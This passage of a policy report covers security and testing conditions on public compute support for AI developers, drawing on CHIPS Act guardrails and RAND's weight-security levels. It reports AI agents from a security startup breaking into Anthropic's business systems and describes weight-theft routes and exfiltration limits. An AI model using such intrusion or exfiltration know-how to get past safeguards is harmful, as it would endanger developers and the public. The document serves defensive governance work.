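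Users must also comply with the EU AI Act "where relevant". The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and protect them from theft, and it presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the rate assumed earlier, 1 million GPU-hours gives about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a seventh of the threshold, so a startup that used only its UK allocation would stay below it.

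The operator can halt any program to protect the system or other users' work. It can also close an account after a serious breach, or if someone's use of the machine creates a security risk "to the System or any third party". Read broadly, this clause could cover a model that is about to help attackers, though it seems to be aimed at ordinary computer misuse. Under the open access call, the government can also pause projects to make room for urgent national work. The UK can therefore stop a training run quickly, but it has no published rule requiring this when a model fails a safety test or its weights are poorly protected.

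Isambard-AI's terms require users to share their useful results with the public, which could work against security, and forbid commercial use of the machine. University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* traces these duties to the grant that paid for Isambard-AI. The same grant lets UKRI inspect financial records and ask for information on outcomes for up to seven years after it ends, but those checks apply to the university and mainly concern how it spends the money. The published terms are for academic research, so startups in the Sovereign AI scheme presumably sign a separate agreement that lifts at least the commercial ban. That agreement would be the natural place for a condition on model weights.

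### What other governments ask for

Other programmes mostly require applicants to be domestic companies with technical ability and a useful project.

| Programme | Support | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Korea's foundation model project | GPUs, supplied in stages | Score well enough to survive each round |
| Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | Part of the cloud bill | A Canadian company with a viable project that benefits the country |
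| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised GPU time, with larger awards for chosen model builders | An eligible Indian user; for model builders, a model suited to Indian languages and needs |
| Japan's GENIAC | Part of the computing cost for chosen developers | Win a competition and share lessons with other participants |
| EU AI factories | Free supercomputer time for startups and small firms | A base in the EU or an associated country, and a project within the scope of the call |

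The EU has less need to put safety conditions in its access terms, because the AI Act applies whether or not a developer takes public support. India treats safety largely as a separate activity, with its own research funding.

Korea's contest comes closest to releasing support in tranches. The government launched it in June 2025 and initially chose five teams (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). They were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In August 2026, the science ministry cut the field from four teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The next six months of GPUs are worth about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). The ministry expects to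 choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

Benchmarks counted for 40 points in the August round, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25. The ministry described no separate category for safety. The gap between first and fourth place was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert judgement and 5 on user ratings, so a safety category worth 10 points could have changed which team was eliminated. But when scores are added together, a team can make up for poor security with better benchmark results. A minimum standard that every team must pass would prevent this.

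The eliminated startup, Motif Technologies, challenged the result and asked the ministry to release the detailed scores. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark, while the three survivors scored between 31 and 37. Yet Motif came last overall. Contestants had also been suspected of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Funders should expect disputed results and suspicions of tuning if a safety test decides who gets tens of millions of dollars. They will need published scoring rules and test questions that developers have not seen.

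Korea is also planning a much larger project, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state equity. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and the rest on training data. Companies must match the state's investment with private money. A government that pays for about half of a frontier project can ask for a lot, so this is a better opportunity for security conditions than any of the smaller compute schemes. But the private investors will have their own demands, which may include a quick release.

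Canada uses the rate of subsidy to influence behaviour. It raised its compute fund from C$300 million to C$1 billion in November 2026 and now pays more when companies use computing owned and run in Canada, according to Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*. The same approach could reward the use of secure data centres, and a company that chose a less secure one would get less help. At present, the Government of Canada (2025) assesses an applicant's experience, the project's fit with the fund's aims and its benefits to Canada. The *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal industry department, limits the fund to companies with fewer than 500 full-time staff. The first 89 recipients got an average of about C$1.3 million, which is too little to pay for expensive defences.

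### Federal land and Executive Order 14141

In January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The companies would pay the full cost of building and running the centres, and bring enough new clean power to match the centres' use. Unlike the published UK terms, the order covered both security and evaluation. Companies had to protect the facilities and the information inside them, which would include model weights, and help the government assess the national security implications of models developed there.

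Leasing public land gives a government some leverage over companies that do not need its money. A rich developer can buy chips, but it cannot easily buy a faster grid connection or permit. Because a data centre cannot be moved, the lease can set rules for decades. However, evicting a tenant from a working data centre would be slow and costly for both sides, so the lease also needs smaller penalties. If the tenant is a cloud company that rents its chips to several developers, the lease must require it to pass the conditions on to them. Most entrants cannot afford to build a data centre, so they would benefit only as customers of one.

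President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before construction was due to begin. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, kept the offer of federal land and sped up permits for large data centres, but did not require tenants to evaluate their models. The conditions would have been harder to remove if companies had signed leases, because a lease binds both sides, though a later administration could still have chosen not to enforce them.

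### Public stakes in AI companies

Recent US proposals for public ownership concern the established leaders. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in June 2026 White House officials were discussing a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and the returns could pay a dividend to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both proposals aimed mainly to share the profits, and neither, as reported, had conditions on security or testing.

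If OpenAI donated the shares, the government would have no payment to withhold, so its influence would depend on the rights that came with them. A small holding without special rights would give it little say, while half of the votes would let it block any decision that needs a majority. Even a small shareholder can negotiate rights such as access to safety test results or a veto over moving model weights abroad. But ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because if voters receive dividends from AI profits, delaying a risky model would reduce their income.

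The US government has also taken shares in return for subsidies, as in its deal with Intel. In May 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in exchange for equity. One of them, GlobalFoundries, reportedly plans to give the government a stake of about 1%.

A small public investor has the least influence in a large funding round. The UK fund joined a round of over £500 million for the chip designer Fractile, alongside CapitalG, Lightspeed and others (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). Even the fund's maximum investment of £10 million would be less than 2% of that, and the company could easily replace it. Equity gives a public investor more influence when it comes early and alongside other support. The fund backed the chemistry company Potential Sciences in a much smaller round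 and also gave it time on public supercomputers (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026)). If the company breaks its terms, the fund can withdraw that time, which it can't do with money it has already invested.

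## How the CHIPS Act wrote its conditions and later relaxed them

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 is the closest model for security conditions on AI funding. It provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States, and restricted what those companies could do in China and other "countries of concern". Congress wrote the main prohibitions into the statute, the Department of Commerce defined them in a regulation, and officials negotiated further terms with each company. Since 2025, Commerce has rewritten many of the contracts, so there is now some evidence about which conditions last.

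### The two prohibitions

The regulation, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), is usually called the guardrails rule. NIST is the part of Commerce that runs the programme. A company that breaks either of the two prohibitions can lose its entire award.

| | Expanding production abroad | Sharing technology |
|---|---|---|
| What a recipient may not do | Make a significant deal that materially expands chip production in a country of concern | Knowingly enter joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" in sensitive fields |
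| Duration | Ten years from the award | The term of the award |
| Who must comply | The recipient and its corporate group, generally companies linked by 80% ownership | The recipient, though its contract can add penalties for breaches by related companies |
| Main exceptions | Some production of older chips | Patents, technical standards, work among related companies, projects already under way |
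| Alternative to full repayment | A mitigation agreement | None for the recipient's own breach |

The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and Commerce can add others. Each company's agreement records the yearly capacity of its existing factories in those countries. An expansion is "material" if new cleanrooms, production lines or other space raise that capacity by more than 5% over the ten years. A plant with a recorded capacity of 100,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a year could add room for 5,000 more without the expansion being material.

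The limits are looser for "legacy" chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometre generation or older. An existing legacy plant is exempt until new space raises its capacity by 10%. Larger expansions and new legacy plants are allowed only if at least 85% of their output by value ends up in final products used in a country of concern. Commerce wanted to avoid subsidising companies that would flood other markets with cheap chips.

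The original definition of material expansion mentioned only existing factories, so it was unclear whether building a new one counted. About three months later, Commerce explicitly added new factories to the definition, as NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. An AI condition that mentions only a developer's current models could make it similarly unclear whether its next model is covered.

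The technology prohibition covers trade secrets and know-how as well as joint research. Foreign entities of concern include companies based in China and companies at least 25% owned by its government. A recipient violates this prohibition only if it acts knowingly, but officials can infer that it knew if it deliberately avoided the facts.

These terms go further than general US law. They may bar a recipient from sharing a technology even if it has an export licence for it, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) told clients they would have to comply with both sets of rules. An AI funder could likewise require more of its recipients than the law requires of all developers.

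### From notice to repayment

The guardrails rule sets out a fixed procedure for factory expansions:

1. The company notifies Commerce of any planned significant deal that may expand production in a country of concern, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice.
2. Commerce consults the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, and gives an initial decision within 90 days. It can also open a review on its own initiative, including after a tip from an outsider.
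3. The company has 14 days to contest the decision, and Commerce then has 60 days to make it final.
4. If the deal is prohibited, the company must abandon it and certify within 45 days that it has done so.
5. A company that has already carried out a prohibited deal, or refuses to stop, owes the government the full award.

If both sides use all their time, a final decision takes 164 days, not counting pauses while Commerce waits for information. Commerce can suspend payments after the initial decision. It can also negotiate an agreement to reduce the security risk, and waive some or all of the repayment if the company complies.

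Under the statute, Commerce must recover the full award if a recipient itself breaks the technology prohibition. Commerce has more discretion over breaches by related companies. Either way, interest runs only from the final finding, so a company that breaks the terms early has interest-free use of the money until then. An AI funder could charge interest from the date of the breach.

The duty to notify applies only to expansions. Commerce must discover prohibited research or licensing itself, although it can demand information within three business days once it opens a review. This is a weakness for anyone copying the design, because sharing technology is much harder to detect than building a factory.

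### What companies got changed

Commerce published a draft in March 2023 and received 27 submissions from chip companies, trade associations and others. The draft treated any deal worth $100,000 or more as significant, counting related spending over the life of the agreement. Companies objected that the threshold was far too low for an industry with such high capital costs. Commerce replaced the figure with one set in each agreement. It also required companies to keep special records only of deals that expand production in a country of concern, rather than of every significant deal.

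The draft rule applied both prohibitions to affiliates, using a 50% ownership test. The final rule uses the statute's 80% test for the expansion prohibition and applies the technology prohibition directly only to the recipient. Commerce worried that a parent company could take the subsidy through one subsidiary and share technology through another, so it kept the power to write penalties into each contract for breaches by any company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it.

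Companies also pointed out that output varies with demand and can rise through routine equipment upgrades. Commerce agreed to measure expansion only by capacity from added physical space, which is more stable and easier to monitor. It also exempted patent licences because patents are already public.

But Commerce refused to raise the 5% and 10% limits or lower the 85% requirement. It also refused to exempt joint research based on public information, because the partners might use that information to make new advances. The companies thus gained more on measurement and paperwork than on the main limits. The drawback of this flexibility was that more terms moved into individual contracts, which officials and companies can later change by agreement.

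### The terms set by contract

Commerce announced its first final award in September 2024, two years after the Act passed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Semiconductors* (2025) that by July 2025 Commerce had made awards to 19 companies for 40 projects, with 161 milestones running to October 2033. The milestones include constructing a building, installing equipment and reaching a minimum level of production. Commerce pays after the company proves it has reached a milestone.

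GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of deadline:

- **Anticipated date**: when the company expects to finish a milestone. Missing it carries no financial penalty.
- **Due date**: the latest date at which the company can finish the milestone and still receive the payment for it.
- **Clawback date**: the deadline for the whole project. If the company misses it, Commerce can demand back money it has already paid.

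The contracts for 27 of the 40 projects also included profit sharing, which requires a company to give the government part of its profits if they exceed a set threshold. Applicants have a reason to understate their expected profits, since this makes a larger subsidy look necessary. Commerce used profit sharing mainly to get honest forecasts and did not aim to collect the money.

The statute requires applicants to make commitments to workers and communities, and the contracts added details. Some contracts required companies to take part in a federal apprenticeship scheme, and some set requirements on childcare for employees.

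### The Intel amendment

Intel signed a $7.865 billion award in November 2024. In August 2025, Intel and the Commerce Department replaced most of the terms. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the amendment removed the remaining project milestones, the profit sharing and any workforce requirements not set by law. In place of the milestones, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs.

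The government then paid the remaining $5.695 billion, 72% of the award, at once. In return it received about 275 million shares and a warrant (a right to buy shares on set terms) for up to 241 million more. Another 159 million shares went into escrow, to be released as the government pays Intel under Secure Enclave, a separate programme to supply chips for defence.

Both guardrail prohibitions stayed in force, as did the bans on spending the award on foreign facilities, dividends or share buybacks. Intel still faces limits on selling control of the company to foreign entities of concern, and it may have to repay some or all of the award if it breaks the remaining terms.

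GAO found that Commerce now treats all six Intel projects as complete because the company has spent enough money. A project can therefore count as complete even if its factory is unfinished. Intel also no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.

The warrant added a new incentive for Intel to keep its chip-making business. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51%, the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Intel's chief financial officer said the equity deal was intended to deter a sale of the business.

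The government's 9.9% stake in Intel was worth $8.9 billion at the time of the deal and about $44.6 billion in July 2026. But the share price does not show whether Intel will build what it originally promised, and Commerce has none of this award left to withhold.

### What happened to the other awards

Intel was an extreme case. GAO counted 49 projects at 24 companies by July 2026 and found that Commerce had amended awards for 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine of the 14 changed their workforce plans, such as by making spending more flexible or removing childcare requirements. Two companies changed milestone dates. One of them delayed the completion of two projects by two years so it could add another that would open sooner. Commerce also removed profit sharing from two projects and revised it for a third.

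In some renegotiations, the government asked more of companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that a subsidy of 4% or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". The chip makers TSMC and Micron brought their subsidy shares below that level by promising to invest more of their own money, though Micron also received another $275 million from the government. The Congressional Research Service found no company that had publicly agreed to give up part of its award to reach 4%.

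By April 2026, companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones and met every due date that applied. They had completed about half of these by the earlier anticipated date. Another 125 milestones were in progress. Nine of those were past their anticipated dates, but none had reached its due date. This is a good record so far, but due dates are the more lenient deadline, and the parties can agree to move them.

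Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion by then, or 42% of the grant money it had awarded. Intel had received 60% of those payments, so the milestone record covers less than half of the spending.

### Do conditions in statute last longer?

The Intel amendment suggests that they do, but the wider record is less tidy.

| Condition or duty | Where it comes from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign expansion and technology sharing | Statute, with details in the rule | Stayed in Intel's amended award |
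| Limits on selling control to foreign entities of concern | Apparently the contract | Stayed in Intel's amended award |
| Project milestones | Contract | Removed for Intel, rescheduled for two other companies |
| Workforce terms | Statute and contract | Commerce removed Intel's extra terms and loosened those of others |
| Environmental review of funded factories | Separate statute | Congress exempted some projects |
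| A national semiconductor research centre | Statute, carried out through an award | Commerce cancelled the award |

Officials could not use a contract with Intel to waive the statutory prohibitions. But those prohibitions also concern China, and terms of that kind tend to keep political support, as Schmitz observed of European subsidies. The limits on selling control of Intel also survived, although the filing lists them separately from the Act's requirements. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the statute and how much to the subject. A condition against foreign theft of model weights would probably benefit from both, while a condition on safety testing might need the statute more.

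The research centre is a clearer counterexample. Commerce had awarded $7.4 billion to a nonprofit called Natcast to run it. In August 2025, Commerce cancelled the award, saying that Natcast's creation had violated federal law, and Natcast closed the next month. Commerce got back most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to outside parties for costs such as leases. The statute still requires a centre. Commerce published a new charter in April 2026, but GAO found that it lacked a sufficiently detailed plan and estimated that the change had set planning back by at least two years.

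A statutory ban on what a company may do can remain in force even if officials lose interest in it, but a duty to run a research centre is met only if an agency spends money and hires people. An AI programme that relied on a government body to test models would have the same weakness. The funder could reduce this risk by approving several outside testers, so that evaluations could continue if the government body closed.

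Recipients also risk not being paid when government priorities change. Commerce stopped paying one company in an advanced packaging programme for milestones it completed between May 2025 and February 2026, and the company then stopped work. An AI entrant that must pay for security before it receives computing time will worry about a similar risk. Reserving its GPU-hours under a contract with the data centre would make the offer more credible.

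### Has any company had to repay?

There is no public record of Commerce using either guardrail clawback. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had not identified any factory award that Commerce had publicly rescinded or reduced. The money recovered from Natcast is not an exception, because that case involved a research award and the organisation's legality.

This does not show that the threat of repayment works. The first awards were less than two years old, and Commerce had expected the rule to affect fewer than ten companies. Companies may be complying, or they may have had no reason to expand in China. Commerce could also have missed a breach or settled one privately through a mitigation agreement.

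The CHIPS programme's written procedures for managing payments are mostly sound. GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025) checked five federal programmes against nine practices for preventing fraud and waste. The CHIPS programme had documented procedures for eight, whereas a programme for hydrogen hubs fell short on five. Commerce's one gap was that it had not considered recovery audits, which search accounts for overpayments. Officials thought these audits were for use after someone had found fraud, and said they would consider them as payments grew. Commerce was the only agency that did not accept GAO's recommendations.

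GAO assessed written procedures, and for four of the nine practices it relied on CHIPS documents from before the awards. It did not test whether Commerce would notice a breach of the guardrails, such as a secret licensing deal, which even perfect payment controls could miss.

### What carries over to AI

The written baseline would work well for AI. An agreement could list the developer's existing models, where it stores their weights and who has access, so the funder can recognise later changes. The duty to give notice even when an exception may apply is also worth copying, because it lets the funder decide borderline cases. Conditions should also cover related companies. Otherwise, a developer could accept computing time through one subsidiary and keep the weights in another with weaker security.

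The profit-sharing clauses suggest a way to handle uncertain forecasts. An applicant may understate how capable its model will be to get lighter security terms. The contract could require stronger protection, at the developer's expense, if the finished model exceeds the forecast. Developers would then have less to gain from a low forecast.

But Commerce's monitoring plans relied on factories being hard to hide. It expected at most ten notices a year, which would cost about $110,000 to review. New plants need expensive equipment and take several years to bring into operation, so Commerce thought the trade press would probably report any plant a company tried to hide. By contrast, someone with access to model weights can copy them without any outwardly visible sign. An AI funder would therefore need access logs and inspections, which cost more and intrude further into the business.

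The guardrails rule requires companies to give notice of a planned expansion but sets no explicit waiting period. This is tolerable for a factory because the company can stop building if Commerce objects. Publishing weights is irreversible, so an AI agreement should forbid release or transfer until the funder has replied. The funder would have to reply in much less than 164 days, or the condition would delay the developer's products by months.

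The word "knowingly" would also need to change. It covers a developer that chooses to share weights with a prohibited partner, but not one whose weights are stolen. Recovering the award after a theft would return public money but leave the thief with the model. The security condition should therefore require specific defences and treat a failure to maintain them as the breach, whether or not anyone has stolen the weights.

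## Writing the condition on protecting model weights

The Isambard-AI terms require users to secure their material "appropriately", but officials have nothing to check under such a clause until a theft has happened. A usable condition specifies the attacker that the defences must withstand, what the defences are and who will test them.

### RAND's five security levels

The US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The report sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level for each. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

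| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical controls it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a modern cloud provider | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews | Not specified |
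| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Very few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, constant penetration testing | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights during use, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, exceptionally trusted suppliers | 8 |

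The main change from SL3 to SL4 is that the defender can no longer rely on software for the most important protections. State hackers know many unpublished software flaws, so these protections must be in specialised hardware, which may mean changing how a data centre is set up. SL4 assumes an attacker that can run more than 100 state-level hacking operations a year, while SL5 covers the few operations that a leading state prioritises most. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

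The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A contract that requires only "SL3" would be open to dispute, so the funder should attach its own dated list of controls.

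### Where the leading developers stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 developers and finds measures to protect weights in all except that of the Korean company Naver. These policies describe what companies intend to do and contain little information about whether the defences work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain a set of protections called ASL-3. In 2025, Anthropic defined the security part of ASL-3 as a high degree of protection against thieves who do not work for a state, which is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. The 2026 policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the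 company reasons that it might fall behind rivals that do not make the same commitments, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models, so its own recommendation for the industry already points to SL4. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic plans a broad hardening of its systems and aims to complete a strong majority of the improvements by July 2027. A funder that required SL4 from an entrant today would be asking for more than Anthropic has promised.

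Large companies also have weak points. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in October. They got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The exposed material included meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off the access that day. It also said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research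 standards.

If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its weights worked. But a thief could use pay records to choose an employee to bribe, and internal messages may reveal how a company trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A condition on weights should therefore cover software suppliers and the accounts of staff with access, as well as the servers.

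The intrusion also suggests that AI is making skilled attacks easier to carry out. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to give increasing help to attackers with few resources. A list of controls that meets SL3 this year may not stop the same criminals in two years, so the contract should let the funder update the list.

### What other security rules suggest

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, compared US security rules in fields such as nuclear power, health care and card payments. The researchers count seven regimes, although they list eight. They found that a regime worked less well if any of four elements was weak:

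- **Leadership and capacity**: The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and had just 60 at one point, while complaints rose.
- **Security requirements**: The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants no longer found it relevant.
- **Verification**: US defence contractors used to certify their own compliance. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic controls such as multifactor login.
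- **Enforcement**: Some power companies ignored the electricity industry's voluntary standards. Congress gave the industry body the power to penalise them in 2005.

The study could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well the companies covered by these rules protect themselves. Its evidence on how regimes fail is stronger.

The researchers then sketched three regimes for AI. The ratings in the table are their own judgements, since nobody has tried these designs.

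| | Mandatory standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All developers of high-risk models | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Companies that choose to join |
| Who runs it | A new institute in the Commerce Department | An extension of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services | An industry consortium |
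| Strongest penalties | Fines and a halt to training | Loss of authorisation | Loss of the certificate, with publicity |
| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Likelihood of compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low |

Authorisation for federal use most closely resembles conditional support, because a developer opts in to gain a benefit and can lose it later. Officials would first decide how much harm a compromised model could do. An accredited outside assessor would then test the developer's security, and the developer would submit a security plan. Approval might last two years, during which the developer would scan for weaknesses and report incidents.

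The proposed tiers depend on the government data that the model handles: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for secret intelligence. A public funder would need to change this basis, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever data the government gives it. The funder would also need to change the top tier, which would be empty until someone achieves SL5.

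A funding condition should also cover every place that holds the weights, including training clusters, research machines and customers' own servers. Federal agencies already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developers need not apply all the same controls to their internal systems, so a thief could steal the weights from those systems.

### Terms that officials can check

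A funder can turn most of the SL2 and SL3 controls into terms like these. The deadlines for reporting and repairs come from Mitch and colleagues' design for mandatory standards, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Subject | Contract term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Full copies of the weights exist only on listed servers | Network scans compared with the list |
| People | No more than 20 people can read the weights, and two must approve any transfer | Access settings and logs |
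| Outgoing data | Copying the full weights over the network would take at least 30 days | A timed test |
| Suppliers | Outside software cannot connect to systems that hold weights without a security review | Inventory and review records |
| Incidents | The developer reports serious ones within 72 hours | Reports compared with system logs |
| Repairs | The developer fixes critical faults in 30 days and moderate ones in 90 | A repeat test |

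The experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some wanted a limit in the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A small company may meet such a limit easily, but it will find it harder to separate duties because the same few people do everything.

The limit on outgoing data relies on the large size of the model files. At 1 megabyte a second, a developer could send about 170,000 words of text each second, but copying a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days. A 200-gigabyte model, which is more likely for an entrant, would take little more than two days, so the contract should set a minimum copying time instead of a fixed speed. For the smaller model, a 30-day minimum means a limit of about 77 kilobytes a second, still enough for 13,000 words. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and RAND's experts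 disagreed sharply about whether it works without disrupting normal business. RAND expects hardware to enforce the limit only from SL4, so a funder could accept a software limit at SL3.

Fixed rules of this kind are easy to understand and enforce. But as Mitch and colleagues point out, companies may treat them as boxes to tick, and some rules will not suit every site. A fence makes sense around a chemical plant but not around a university campus where one building stores dangerous chemicals. Chemical plants instead had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, and could choose how to meet them. But each plant had to write a security plan and officials had to judge it, and both may lack the expertise to do so. The card payment industry combines the two approaches. Companies follow detailed rules but can use another method if they show that it achieves the same goal.

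### Testing the defences

For AI, the most direct test of the outcome is to hire people to attempt a theft. A funder could ask the developer to store a dummy file as large as the weights, and pay an outside team to try to steal it. RAND's SL3 list calls for an elite team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and for tests of what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers also need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

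A failed attempt is stronger evidence that the defences work when the testers are good. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the defences have a hole a real attacker could use, and that good testers would find such a hole 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 15%. If weaker testers, who would find it only 20% of the time, find nothing, the chance falls only to about 26%. A developer that chooses its own testers has a reason to choose weak ones, so the funder should appoint or at least approve them.

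Testers also tend to stop once they have found one way in, but a thief can use any of the others. RAND stresses that strong defences against one type of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. The funder should therefore set a minimum standard for each type, such as hacking, physical entry and bribery, rather than average the scores. At SL2 and SL3, where experts mostly agree on which controls work, a list of required controls backed by yearly tests is probably enough. At SL4 experts agree less, so the contract should give more weight to the tests.

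### Matching the level to the model

An entrant's first models may be far less capable than the leaders', and SL4 would be very expensive and make the entrant much less productive for little gain in safety. Mitch and colleagues suggest tiers based on training compute. Developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need defences against states, those between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> would need to meet basic controls with yearly audits, and those below 10<sup>23</sup> would certify themselves.

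Compute is easy to estimate before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger. The UK's maximum award of 1 million GPU-hours and the hypothetical award of 50 million would both fall in the middle tier. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs can also get a more capable model from the same compute. It would be better to use compute to decide when a model needs testing, and the test results to set the level.

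The level should also depend on what a thief would gain, which is little if an equally capable model is free to download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. An entrant whose model is a year behind the leaders therefore has little that a weapon-maker or hacker would need to steal. But the comparison must cover each dangerous ability separately, because a model that is average overall may be unusually good at biology.

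The following tiers adapt Anthropic's thresholds, and count only abilities beyond those of downloadable models.

| What tests show the model can do | Minimum level | Likely thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dangerous that downloadable models cannot do | SL2 | Opportunists |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | SL3 | Criminals, terrorists and insiders |
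| Replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, or automate AI research | SL4 | States as well |

For the middle tier, Anthropic's 2026 recommendation to the industry mentions only precautions against opportunistic theft, but SL3 is the safer choice because RAND's SL2 does not cover disloyal employees, who are among the biggest risks at that level. Anthropic also recommends trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must make a formal safety case. Tiers based on a model's abilities do this without exempting a small company that builds a dangerous model.

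### When to move up, and how fast

A developer that waits for its final test results before improving its security will be too late. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 takes 18 months, while training and testing a model takes six. If the developer starts improving security when the results arrive, a dangerous model will have weak protection for 18 months. If it starts when training begins, that period is still 12 months. To avoid it, the developer must start a year before training. The first trigger should therefore be the developer's plan for its next model, with later triggers at set points during training.

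Some defences take years to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because developers must plan these furthest ahead. An entrant at SL2 does not need these defences yet, but the funder could require it to choose a data centre that the owner can upgrade later. Developers can add most software and access controls sooner, so six months might be enough to move from SL2 to SL3.

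The contract should define the next tier before the developer reaches it. Otherwise, the two sides would be negotiating new terms just when the developer is most eager to release its model. METR quotes a similar rule in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached.

Forecasts will sometimes be wrong. If a model crosses a threshold earlier than expected, the developer should stop training and keep the weights encrypted and offline, or move them to a facility that already meets the higher security level, perhaps one that the government provides. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 company policies, but a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did. A funding contract can require the developer to pause regardless of what competitors do. The contract should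 also let the developer move down a level when downloadable models match its model's abilities, so that the developer does not pay to guard abilities that anyone can get.

### Developers that plan to publish their weights

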